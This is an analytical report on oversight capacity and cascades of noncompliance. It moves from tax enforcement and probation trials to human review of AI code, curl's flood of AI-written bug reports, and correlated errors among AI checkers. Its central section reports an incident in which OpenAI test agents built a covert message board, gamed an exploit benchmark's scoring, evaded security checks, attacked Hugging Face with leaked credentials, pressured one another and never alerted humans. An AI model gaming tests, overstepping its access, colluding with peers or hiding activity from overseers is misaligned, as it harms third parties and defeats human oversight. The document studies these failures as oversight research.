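The experiment is good evidence that a fixed number of garnishments collects more tax when debtors know whose money will be garnished first. It doesn't show that the method can end a tax riot, because Jesús María wasn't in one. Only 12% of its property taxes were overdue at the end of 2020. It had also ruled out tax amnesties for two years, which made its threats more believable than many other governments' threats.

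Trials with people on probation have had mixed results. HOPE (Hawaii's Opportunity Probation with Enforcement) began in Honolulu in 2004. A judge warned probationers, many of them drug users, that every violation would bring an immediate but short stay in jail. Probation officers then tested them for drugs often and at random. *Managing Drug Involved Probationers with Swift and Certain Sanctions* (2009), by Angela Hawken and Mark Kleiman, reports a randomised trial of the programme with 493 people. Within a year, police had arrested 21% of the HOPE group for new crimes, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation.

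Later trials of HOPE didn't reproduce the original results. In 2016, Pamela Lattimore and colleagues reported no significant overall difference in new arrests between HOPE and ordinary probation among about 1,500 probationers in Arkansas, Massachusetts, Oregon and Texas. A trial with 400 people in Delaware also found no benefit. Supporters of HOPE replied that the new sites had not copied the original program closely enough.

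None of these trials tested whether compliance spreads from one group to the next. But their failure matters for the priority method, which depends on the first group complying. If its members keep violating even when punishment is certain, they use up the investigations, leaving none to deter the next group.

### Spot checks on AI agents

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) tested spot checks on AI agents in a simulation. One agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, proposed trades, and another, acting as risk manager, approved or rejected them. The trader attached up to four claims that a program could check, such as that the risk was within the agreed limit. The risk manager audited 30% of the proposals. When each audit covered one randomly chosen claim, 0.6% of the approved trades broke the rules. When it covered all four, 1.0% did, so checking one claim worked about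 as well as checking four. The researchers take this as a sign that the prospect of a small random check keeps agents honest.

Their own numbers make this doubtful. In the standard version, the trader gained 1 for getting a bad trade approved and lost 2 if it was detected. Ignoring the small penalty for writing an explanation, it therefore gains on average by misreporting whenever the chance of detection is below one third. An audit rate of 30% is too low to deter misreporting, even if every audit succeeds. If one of the four claims is false and the audit covers only one, the chance of detection is 7.5%. The one-claim audits detected nothing. Bad approvals also stayed below 1% in a version without audits, so either the trader was mostly honest anyway or the approval rules kept bad trades out.

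The simulation also leaves out the conditions that make spot checks fail in the inspection model. Each deal was a single encounter, and the auditor always had access to the facts. The audit rate stayed at 30% no matter how many proposals failed. The simulation had one trader and unlimited follow-up capacity, so agents couldn't defect together or overwhelm the auditor.

### People as reviewers of agents' work

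People who review AI agents' work often miss problems in it, whereas the inspection model assumes that an investigation always finds the violation. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it contained an error that made the automatic tests fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a hidden error but passed the tests. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

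Participants failed to fix the hidden error in 43 of the 71 tasks with usable results. In 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Those who caught the error spent almost twice as long on the task, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden errors and beginners 17%, but frequent use of AI agents made no measurable difference.

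The participants caught about 40% of hidden errors. If investigators in the earlier example had the same success rate, 50 investigations would lead to only 20 punishments, and the breaking point would fall from 500 violators to 200. These numbers are only illustrative, because the participants' success rate varied from 8% to 75% depending on the programming task.

Attention also seemed to fade quickly. Participants caught a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and participants did no better overall after seeing a visible failure than before. If the pattern holds, reviewers become less watchful when an agent does good work, and a rise in visible failures would make them more watchful again, but a rise in hidden errors would not.

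Experienced professionals take similar shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. Some of them treated passed tests as a guarantee that an agent's code was correct. They also did much of their oversight before there was anything to review, by setting limits for the agent and planning the work with it. Fewer mistakes then reach the reviewer, which leaves more capacity for follow-up.

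Reviewers' capacity to check agents' work may shrink over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who mostly approve an agent's requests gradually lose the skills they need to spot mistakes. They call for training reviewers and rotating them, among other measures. Their argument relies on earlier research, much of it on older kinds of automation, and they don't measure how fast reviewers of AI agents lose their skills.

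An organisation can measure whether its reviewers are keeping up. Reid and colleagues, who warn of oversight saturation, recommend slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. They also suggest comparing decisions made under normal pressure with decisions on the same cases made with enough time. The organisation can also look for warning signs in the age of the queue, the time spent on each item and how often reviewers overrule an agent. A consistently high approval rate is of little use as a measure, because it could reflect good agents or tired reviewers.

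Reid and colleagues also recommend sorting actions by risk, so that people examine the irreversible or unfamiliar ones and software handles the rest. This saves reviewers' time, but it doesn't lead more participants to comply, as publishing an order of priority can. Debtors in Lima paid to avoid garnishment, but an agent won't make fewer honest mistakes because it is high on a list, although the company that runs it might respond by reducing them. AI reviewers could add capacity, provided they don't make the same mistakes as the agents they check.

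### The curl project's flood of security reports

The developers of curl, a widely used free program for transferring data over the internet, rely on outsiders to report security flaws. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), by lead maintainer Daniel Stenberg, describes the process as of September 2025. Seven experienced developers handled three or four reports a week. Most reports turned out not to be security problems, but assessing one could take from hours to several days and usually involved several people. This was manageable as long as outsiders had to put real effort into finding and describing a flaw, but AI tools removed much of that effort.

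At first, the problem was that curl paid rewards for confirmed flaws and people used AI to submit plausible but worthless reports. The team received seven reports within sixteen hours in January 2026, according to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*. According to LWN, Stenberg had tried several ways to discourage such reports. He required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked only to some degree. curl stopped paying rewards on 1 February.

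An announced order of priority would have had the same problem as the bans. The authorities in Lima could threaten particular people because those people had property, an address and a bank account, but a threat does little to deter someone who can return under a new name.

The overload then grew worse even though the reports improved. Stenberg wrote in April, in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before the flood of AI reports. Nearly all reporters now used AI. In May he put the rate at more than one a day, in a post quoted by Willison (2026). In late October about ten arrived each day for most of a week, according to his weekly email of 24 October 2026. That is roughly twenty times the rate of September 2025.

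This looks more like a common shock than a cascade. Better tools reached many people at once, and nobody needed to see others sending reports before sending their own. Developers of Firefox, the Linux kernel, Python and other projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend, which also suggests a shared cause. The reporters were mostly doing something useful, and they defected only in the sense that they sent more reports than the arrangement was built for.

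curl's team responded in several ways. It accepted no vulnerability reports at all in July, as Stenberg had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). Like a bank that suspends withdrawals, this gave the developers time without removing the underlying problem, and they postponed the next release by two weeks to deal with whatever had piled up. The team also limited each contributor to two open proposals for changes to the code. A cap of this kind protects reviewers from a few very active contributors, but it can't protect them from a large number of new ones.

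From 26 October, curl handled only serious vulnerabilities in private and moved all others to its public issue tracker. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg explained that over 90% of reports had been below that level. The change doesn't reduce the work per report, but it lets volunteers share it. It also gives attackers more time to exploit minor flaws before a fix is ready. The team had considered dismissing the least serious reports but decided against it because reporters can appeal to CVE, the international catalogue of software vulnerabilities, which would then list a real flaw without curl's involvement.

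curl had asked to join a scanning service run by Anthropic, and on 5 November the service sent it 45 suspected vulnerabilities in a single email, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). Stenberg wrote in an email of 14 November that the team had confirmed five of them and considered almost all the others ordinary bugs. At the September 2025 rate, 45 reports would have taken about three months to arrive.

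The pressure then eased for a while. In the week before Stenberg's email of 21 November, the team received eight new reports, none of which described a real vulnerability, and more volunteers were offering fixes. This does not yet show that the new policy worked, since the number of reports had risen and fallen before. In early December the scanning service sent another 25 findings. The team was preparing a release that would disclose 19 vulnerabilities, and Stenberg wrote on 5 December that the team would not look at the new findings until the release was out.

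## AI agents joining a forbidden project: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing joined a forbidden project on a message board they had set up themselves, where they could see one another taking part. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. At least one agent cited its peers' participation as a reason to continue, which suggests a cascade. But most of the agents were copies of one model working on similar tasks, so they might have acted alike without copying one another.

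### From isolated agents to a shared attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit security flaws. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. But they could all install software from the same internal service, where some of them noticed traces of the others and worked out how to leave messages.

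*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructed what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

| Approximate time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 17:00 | Agents begin to exchange messages on a first board |
| 8 July, 23:00 | An agent that doesn't know about the first board asks for help on what becomes the main one |
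| 9 July, 02:00 | 53 agents have posted on the main board |
| 9 July, 05:00 | 76 agents have posted |
| 9 July, 09:00 | A new agent with a larger computing budget introduces itself, takes over the founder's notes and later assigns work to many others |
| 10 July, 09:40 | An agent finds exposed Hugging Face login credentials online and posts them on the board |
| 11 July, 04:40 | The same agent gets a Hugging Face server to disclose data |
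| 11 July, 08:00–09:00 | More agents join the attack than in any other hour |
| 11 July, 16:00 | Agents run their own commands on a Hugging Face server, and most messages now concern the attack |
| 12 July, 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop at the same moment, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |

By the end of 13 July, the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents four days later.

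Most of the agents hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how to deceive the test's scoring system, and they evaded automated security checks along the way. They weren't looking for the flags, because within hours of the board's creation they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scoring system would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. The false belief kept a whole group of agents busy for days, like the contact list that o3 invented in AI Village.

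### What the agents gave as reasons

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the peak hour and tag each agent's reasons for joining. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring system, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
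| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| A way to reset the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping peers or strengthening the group | 21 |

Most of these reasons concern what an agent hoped to find. None of the tags covers plain imitation, and an agent can copy others without writing that it is doing so. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." It cited both the impossibility of its task, a condition it shared with many other agents, and the conduct of its peers.

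Some agents influenced others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Agents could also restrain each other. One asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner through a system the agents had broken into. Another vetoed this as social engineering, and the agent that had asked obeyed.

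Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. A few agents called the attack unethical and stayed out of it.

Wijk and colleagues also searched all the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to what the others were doing. They found between three and six such agents, none of which alerted a human. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, some saw no way to reach one, and others posted their concerns on the message board.

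If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of alerting someone, the chance that all of them stayed silent would have been 0.99¹²⁰⁰, or about one in 170,000. So either each agent's chance was far below 1%, or they all stayed silent for a shared reason. In both cases, a company that relies on at least one agent to speak up gains little by adding more copies of the same agent.

### Granovetter's threshold model

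*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, sets out the classic model of how people join a crowd. It covers choices between two actions, such as joining a riot or staying out, when the benefits and drawbacks of each depend on how many others choose each. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks for that person, who then joins too.

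Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts a riot alone. The person with threshold 1 joins once there is one rioter, the person with threshold 2 joins once there are two, and so on until all 100 have joined.

Now suppose the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first person still riots, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Someone who saw the two outcomes might conclude that the first crowd was violent and the second peaceful, although 99 of the 100 people have the same thresholds in both.

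Let F(x) be the number of people whose threshold is x or lower. If x people have joined at one step, F(x) have joined at the next, and the process stops when F(x) = x. In the first crowd, F(0) = 1, F(1) = 2, and so on until all 100 people have joined. In the second, F(0) = 1 and F(1) = 1, so the process stops after one person has joined.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the outcome less sensitive to small differences between groups. Suppose each of the 99 people who hold back in the second crowd has a 1% chance per step of joining anyway. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99⁹⁹, or 63%, at every step. Once there is a second rioter, the two people with threshold 2 join, and everyone else then follows.

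Copies of one AI model probably have more similar thresholds than people do. If all 100 participants had a threshold of 20, nobody would join until 20 had joined for some other reason, and then the remaining 80 would all join at once.

### Testing the model against the incident

On 11 July, the share of agents on the board that were taking part in the attack rose within hours from about 20% to over 90%. Such a jump would occur if nearly all the agents were willing to join once about 20% were taking part. But the jump began soon after one agent had extracted data from a Hugging Face server and another had repeated this and posted the method. This news made the attack more promising for every agent that read it, however many others were taking part, so it could have caused the jump even if no agent was imitating the others.

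Without the founder of the main board, another agent would probably have started one before long, so the board's origins don't fit the fragile crowd with one missing link. Two agents started separate boards within about six hours, the second without knowing of the first. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents had also been leaving each other messages on the same kind of service since May, until the company rebuilt the service in early July and erased the messages.

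The board's early growth doesn't look like a chain of recruitment either. Recruitment by existing members should speed up as their number grows, but the board gained 53 active agents in its first three hours and only 23 in the next three. Many of the later arrivals came after OpenAI launched more batches of agents on 10 and 11 July.

Granovetter's model also assumes that people join when it benefits them, but some agents on the board volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, because the results would help the others. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that used the others' work without contributing. An agent that cared only about its own score would have done better to let others attack Hugging Face and then read what they found. The incident therefore lacked the first-mover advantage of a bank run. It did have complementarity, since every discovery on the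 board made the next step easier for everyone, and a shared signal in the news of 11 July.

### Imitation or common causes

About 95% of the attackers ran on one internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Some copies had already communicated through improvised channels during training, and the training had reinforced this behaviour. These agents therefore shared an inclination to persist and work together before they read any messages on the board.

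They also had similar tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and some of these may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A task from this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Part of this difference may arise because agents with solvable tasks finished early and had less time to find the board. OpenAI found that agents with more computing effort available were more likely to take part.

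The agents' instructions and software were another common cause. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software, which the agents in the incident did not have.

A second model had access to the board, which allows a rough comparison. The main set of transcripts covers 1,196 agents that OpenAI selected because they had used the board. Of these, 122 ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company has released to the public, and 1,074 ran on the research model. Sol agents made up about 5% of the 700 attackers, which implies that about 35 Sol agents joined (29%), compared with about 665 agents on the research model (62%). The comparison doesn't account for differences in when the agents ran or how long they could work, but it suggests that an agent's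 model affected whether it joined, even when it could see what others were doing.

Even the choice of Hugging Face as a target had a precedent. In May, during training, an agent looking for a missing file reasoned that the file might have come from Hugging Face. It searched there with a login credential that someone had exposed online.

Measuring imitation would require giving agents the same news about Hugging Face while varying how many peers they saw taking part. Outside researchers can't run this experiment on the research model because OpenAI has restricted access to it. Wijk and colleagues couldn't query it either. They traced many messages to the agents that wrote and read them, but their published results don't compare agents that saw many attackers with agents that saw few.

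Common causes probably explain why so many agents wanted to cheat and welcomed the board. The board better explains why hundreds of them attacked the same company on the same day, because it gave them all what one agent had found. This is a kind of contagion, but it works by making defection easier and doesn't require any wish to conform.

### Tipping experiments with language models

In controlled experiments, researchers decide what each agent sees. Most of these experiments use a naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and try to choose the same name for something. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which one agent says a name to another. If the second agent already knows the name, both forget all others. If not, the second agent learns it. Repeated meetings can lead the whole group to settle on one name,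 even though no agent sees the whole group.

Researchers can then add committed agents that always use a different name. The tipping point is the smallest share of committed agents that overturns the group's convention. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli used such a game in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) and found that groups of language models formed conventions without central direction, and that committed minorities could overturn them. For comparison, they cite tipping points of 10–40% in theory, 25% in experiments with people, and an estimated 0.3% at the lowest for some real social changes.

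Later experiments varied the size of the group:

- *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports a group of 24 agents in which six committed ones, or 25%, completely replaced the convention within 162 interactions. That is an average of 13.5 interactions per agent. A result for one share doesn't reveal whether fewer than six would have been enough.
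- *Indirect tipping* (2026) tested groups of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents. As the groups grew, the share needed approached the value that a mathematical model predicts for very large populations. In large groups, the number of committed agents needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to the group.

*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) defines the tipping point as the smallest share of committed agents that overturns the convention in at least half of 200 runs. A group with a slightly smaller share can still tip in many runs.

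The problem of common causes also arises in these experiments. If a model already prefers one of two names, a group may switch to it partly because every agent shares that preference. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* controls for this by testing each pair of names in both directions, with committed agents pushing first for one name and then for the other. The same comparison can't be made for the July incident, which happened only once and in one direction.

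The naming-game experiments establish that a minority can tip a group of language models, but they can't supply a tipping point for agents in a security test. The 25% in those games is therefore a poor comparison for the 20% of agents that were attacking Hugging Face before the jump. The games reward agents for matching one another, so strategic complementarity is part of the design, and no news arrives halfway through to change what is worth doing. Choosing a name is also harmless, while many of the agents in July recognised that they were breaking rules. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) warns that social simulations with language models are still unreliable because the models behave inconsistently and have biases.

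### The limits of the investigation

Much of what is known about the agents' reasoning comes from an investigation by Wijk and colleagues, who spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI let them examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or what agents did to the company's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text.

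The investigators' material changed a great deal between visits. The first set of about 285 transcripts turned out to contain only about 30% of the relevant activity, while the final set of about 1,300 covered a little over 90%. About 7% of the final set included small falsifications by the agents. The investigators found only obvious tests of this kind but couldn't rule out subtler ones.

Most transcripts were far too long to read in full, so the investigators left much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. One of these AI analysts overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two datasets. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they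 were studying, a risk whenever a model checks similar models. The investigators had no time to check the tags for the 100 joiners carefully, so the count of 21 tagged as wanting to help their peers is only rough. The number of messages is more reliable, because it comes mainly from simple text searches.

### Monitors that were not running

OpenAI has monitoring software that reads models' written reasoning and raises an alarm when it finds signs of misconduct. The company had used it on much of its other work, but it wasn't running on the evaluations in July. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The alert would have come by early on 10 July, when the main board was little more than a day old.

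The absence of monitoring weakens the case for blaming the cascade. The monitors check the reasoning of individual agents, so they could have flagged the first few whether or not others later copied them. The attack therefore does not show that many agents can overwhelm this kind of oversight. The exchanges on the board may still explain how the attack grew so large.

OpenAI's estimate benefits from hindsight, however, because the company had improved its monitors' ability to detect this type of behaviour during its investigation. Monitoring also helps only if someone acts on the alarms. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several earlier signals. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents that were taking ExploitGym and using an improvised message board. The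 staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

OpenAI could stop all the agents by ending one set of tests, as it did after the alert of 19 July. Inspectors on New York's buses have to deal with each fare evader separately, so follow-up capacity limits them in a way it did not limit OpenAI. When many participants defect because of something their overseers control, one decision can deal with all of them. OpenAI has since required staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also paused part of its model training, while others in the industry called for a wider slowdown.

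## AI models that check one another

None of the agents on the July message board reported the others to a human. Yet developers increasingly rely on language models to check other models' work, often by having several vote so that one faulty model does no harm. The number of faulty models such a group can tolerate depends on how the models communicate and whether they tend to fail together.

### Agreement among members who may lie

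Computer scientists first studied this problem in systems of several computers, where a broken part may send different information to different neighbours. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) described it as a problem for generals who surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, who then tell each other what they received. Some of the generals, perhaps including the commander, are traitors. A solution must ensure that all loyal lieutenants carry out the same order, and that they carry out the commander's order if he is loyal.

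If one of three generals is a traitor, the loyal ones can't be guaranteed to act together. Suppose the first lieutenant receives an order to attack, but the second tells him that the commander ordered a retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander sent them different orders, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. But if the commander is the traitor and ordered the second lieutenant to retreat, the second lieutenant has to obey for the same reason, so one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats.

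A fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders. If one lieutenant lies, each of the other two still has two true versions out of three. If the commander lies, the lieutenants are all loyal, so they compare the same three orders and reach the same conclusion. In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors, so it needs four for one traitor, seven for two and ten for three. The method fails once a third of the members are traitors. Signed messages remove this limit, because a lieutenant can't misreport an order that carries the commander's signature, and the lieutenants can detect a commander who signs two different orders.

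The limit applies to members who must reach agreement by talking to each other. If a trusted program collects one vote from each member, no member can tell different colleagues different things, and a group of 2f + 1 is large enough to outvote f faulty members. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a design in which AI agents vote on the parts of a task, uses this smaller number on the grounds that models' errors are honest mistakes. The vote still fails if more than f members make the same honest mistake.

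Experiments with deliberate saboteurs have given very different results. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents running on small Qwen models had to agree on a number, with no reason to prefer one to another. A single saboteur made agreement collapse, and larger groups had more trouble agreeing even without one. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that agents solving school maths problems kept to a consensus even when six of the seven were malicious. The task probably explains much of the difference. An agent that can solve a maths problem itself can ignore six wrong answers, but when any number will do, it has no right answer to rely on. The one-third limit also describes what a group can guarantee against the worst possible traitors, and real saboteurs may be less skilful.

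### Peer k-oversight

A group can sometimes need fewer members to prevent harm than to reach agreement. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) defines peer k-oversight, which a group has if at least k of its agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. An agent is responsible if at some point it could have ensured that no harm would follow, whatever the others did.

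In their example, six factories take turns dumping one load of pollutant each. Every factory can choose between two of three lakes. Each lake borders four factories, and its fish die only if all four dump there. Three AI agents make the decisions: Red for factories 1 and 4, Amber for 2 and 5, and Green for 3 and 6.

If the first three loads go to three different lakes, no lake can reach four. Otherwise, one lake has received two loads. Only two of the remaining factories border that lake, and different agents control them, so either agent can save the fish by dumping elsewhere. Whenever fish die, two agents could each have prevented it, so the group has 2-oversight.

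A group with k-oversight can withstand k − 1 rogue agents if the others use their chances to prevent harm. It has no guarantee against k rogue agents. Red and Amber together control all four factories on one of the lakes, so they can kill its fish whatever Green does.

Adding agents doesn't necessarily increase k. The six factories also have 2-oversight with just two agents, one for the first three factories and one for the last three, because either agent can spread its own loads evenly over the lakes. Mohsen and Naumov prove more generally that if some way of dividing up the decisions gives k-oversight, so does a division among only k agents. They also give an efficient procedure for finding such a division or showing that none exists.

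Two agents can thus guard against one rogue, while the generals need four members to cope with one traitor. The generals have to act together, whereas each agent that is responsible in Mohsen and Naumov's sense can block the harm alone. But their proof depends on the number of agents and doesn't account for how likely they are to fail together. If Red and Amber run on the same model and both misjudge the situation in the same way, the fish die just as they would if the two had conspired.

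### Three checkers with a common blind spot

Suppose three AI checkers examine the same work and each misses 10% of faults. If they err independently, all three miss a given fault with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that half of each checker's misses have a common cause, such as a type of fault that none of them learned to recognise. All three then miss 5% of faults for that reason. Each also misses another 5% on its own, which is about 5.3% of the remaining 95%. The share that gets past all three is

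0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501,

or about 5%. Fifty times as many faults get through, although each checker is as good as before. Even a hundred such checkers would miss 5%.

The correlation between any two checkers' errors in this example is 0.47, on a scale where 0 means that they err independently and 1 that they always err together. Statisticians convert such a correlation, ρ, into the number of independent votes that n correlated votes are worth:

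n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Three checkers with a correlation of 0.47 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Adding more checkers with the same correlation can't raise that number above 1 divided by the correlation, or about 2.1.

### How similar models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance. Being from the same company raised the rate by only 2 to 7 percentage points. More accurate models agreed on more of their mistakes, even across companies.

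That measure leaves out how often two models are wrong about the same question. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use one that covers both. They take the rate at which two models agree, subtract the rate expected of independent models with the same accuracy, and divide the result by its largest possible value. Zero means the models agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 means complete agreement. Among 130 models, similarity rose with accuracy, even though the researchers compared only models from different developers.

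Goel and colleagues also had nine models grade other models' answers without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between mark and similarity. When the researchers controlled for the graded models' accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65. They don't claim that similarity causes the higher marks. Testing that would require making a model less similar to its grader without making it less capable, which is an unsolved problem.

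In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Over 1,000 items, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, but the correlation was no lower, at 0.44, when the models had to pick the better of two answers and the right choice was clear.

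More capable models can be even more alike in their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. On average, a pair of models erred on the same case 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

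Long before language models, programmers hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found in an experiment that independently written versions often failed on the same inputs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested the approach with twelve language models and 224 programming problems in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Voting among five versions raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the versions had failed independently.

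Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a large group fails together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 developers. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Chen explains the excess with the formula from the three-checker example, in which everyone fails on some problems. With only 17 such cases, the true rate could be as low as 3%. Some of the 17 could also reflect mistakes in the answer key, which would look the same as a shared blind spot.

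The question format also mattered. Each of 130 multiple-choice science questions was answered correctly by at least one of the models Chen tested, probably in part because one of many models can guess right. When the models had to write out answers to 79 of these questions, there were 10 that no model answered correctly.

### Shared mistakes and collusion

All these studies of similarity measured shared mistakes. The models answered separately and could not coordinate, so the correlations are not evidence of collusion. The experiments with saboteurs, by contrast, measured deliberate disruption. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) also distinguishes faulty agents from adversarial ones.

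AI agents that collude respond to one another's messages or actions, while agents with a common blind spot would make the same mistakes even if they had never been in contact. This difference doesn't depend on whether the agents have intentions. Reid and colleagues use "colluding" for a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying anything like human intent.

Collusion and shared blind spots need different safeguards. Cutting off communication between checkers makes collusion harder but doesn't fix a shared blind spot. Planting known errors in the work shows which of them all the checkers miss, but colluding checkers could report the planted errors and still cover for one another elsewhere. Checkers that make different mistakes can still collude. In July, agents running on two different models took part in the same attack.

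### Whether more varied checkers help

Using different models is better than using copies of one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, and two from different models had a correlation of 0.59. Thirty answers were therefore equivalent to 1.08 independent ones if they came from one model and 1.65 if each came from a different model. In Nogueira and colleagues' programming test, a vote among five versions from one model achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Chen found that three different models of similar quality beat three answers from the best of them by an average of 2.7 percentage points.

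Choosing models from different developers adds little. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different ones. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best model from each developer, the panel's worth fell from 2.2 votes to 1.9. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that the larger of two Qwen models shared more errors with a model from Google's Gemma family than with the smaller Qwen. However, a checker from another developer avoids the bias towards a model's own family, which *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found in judges from all four families it tested.

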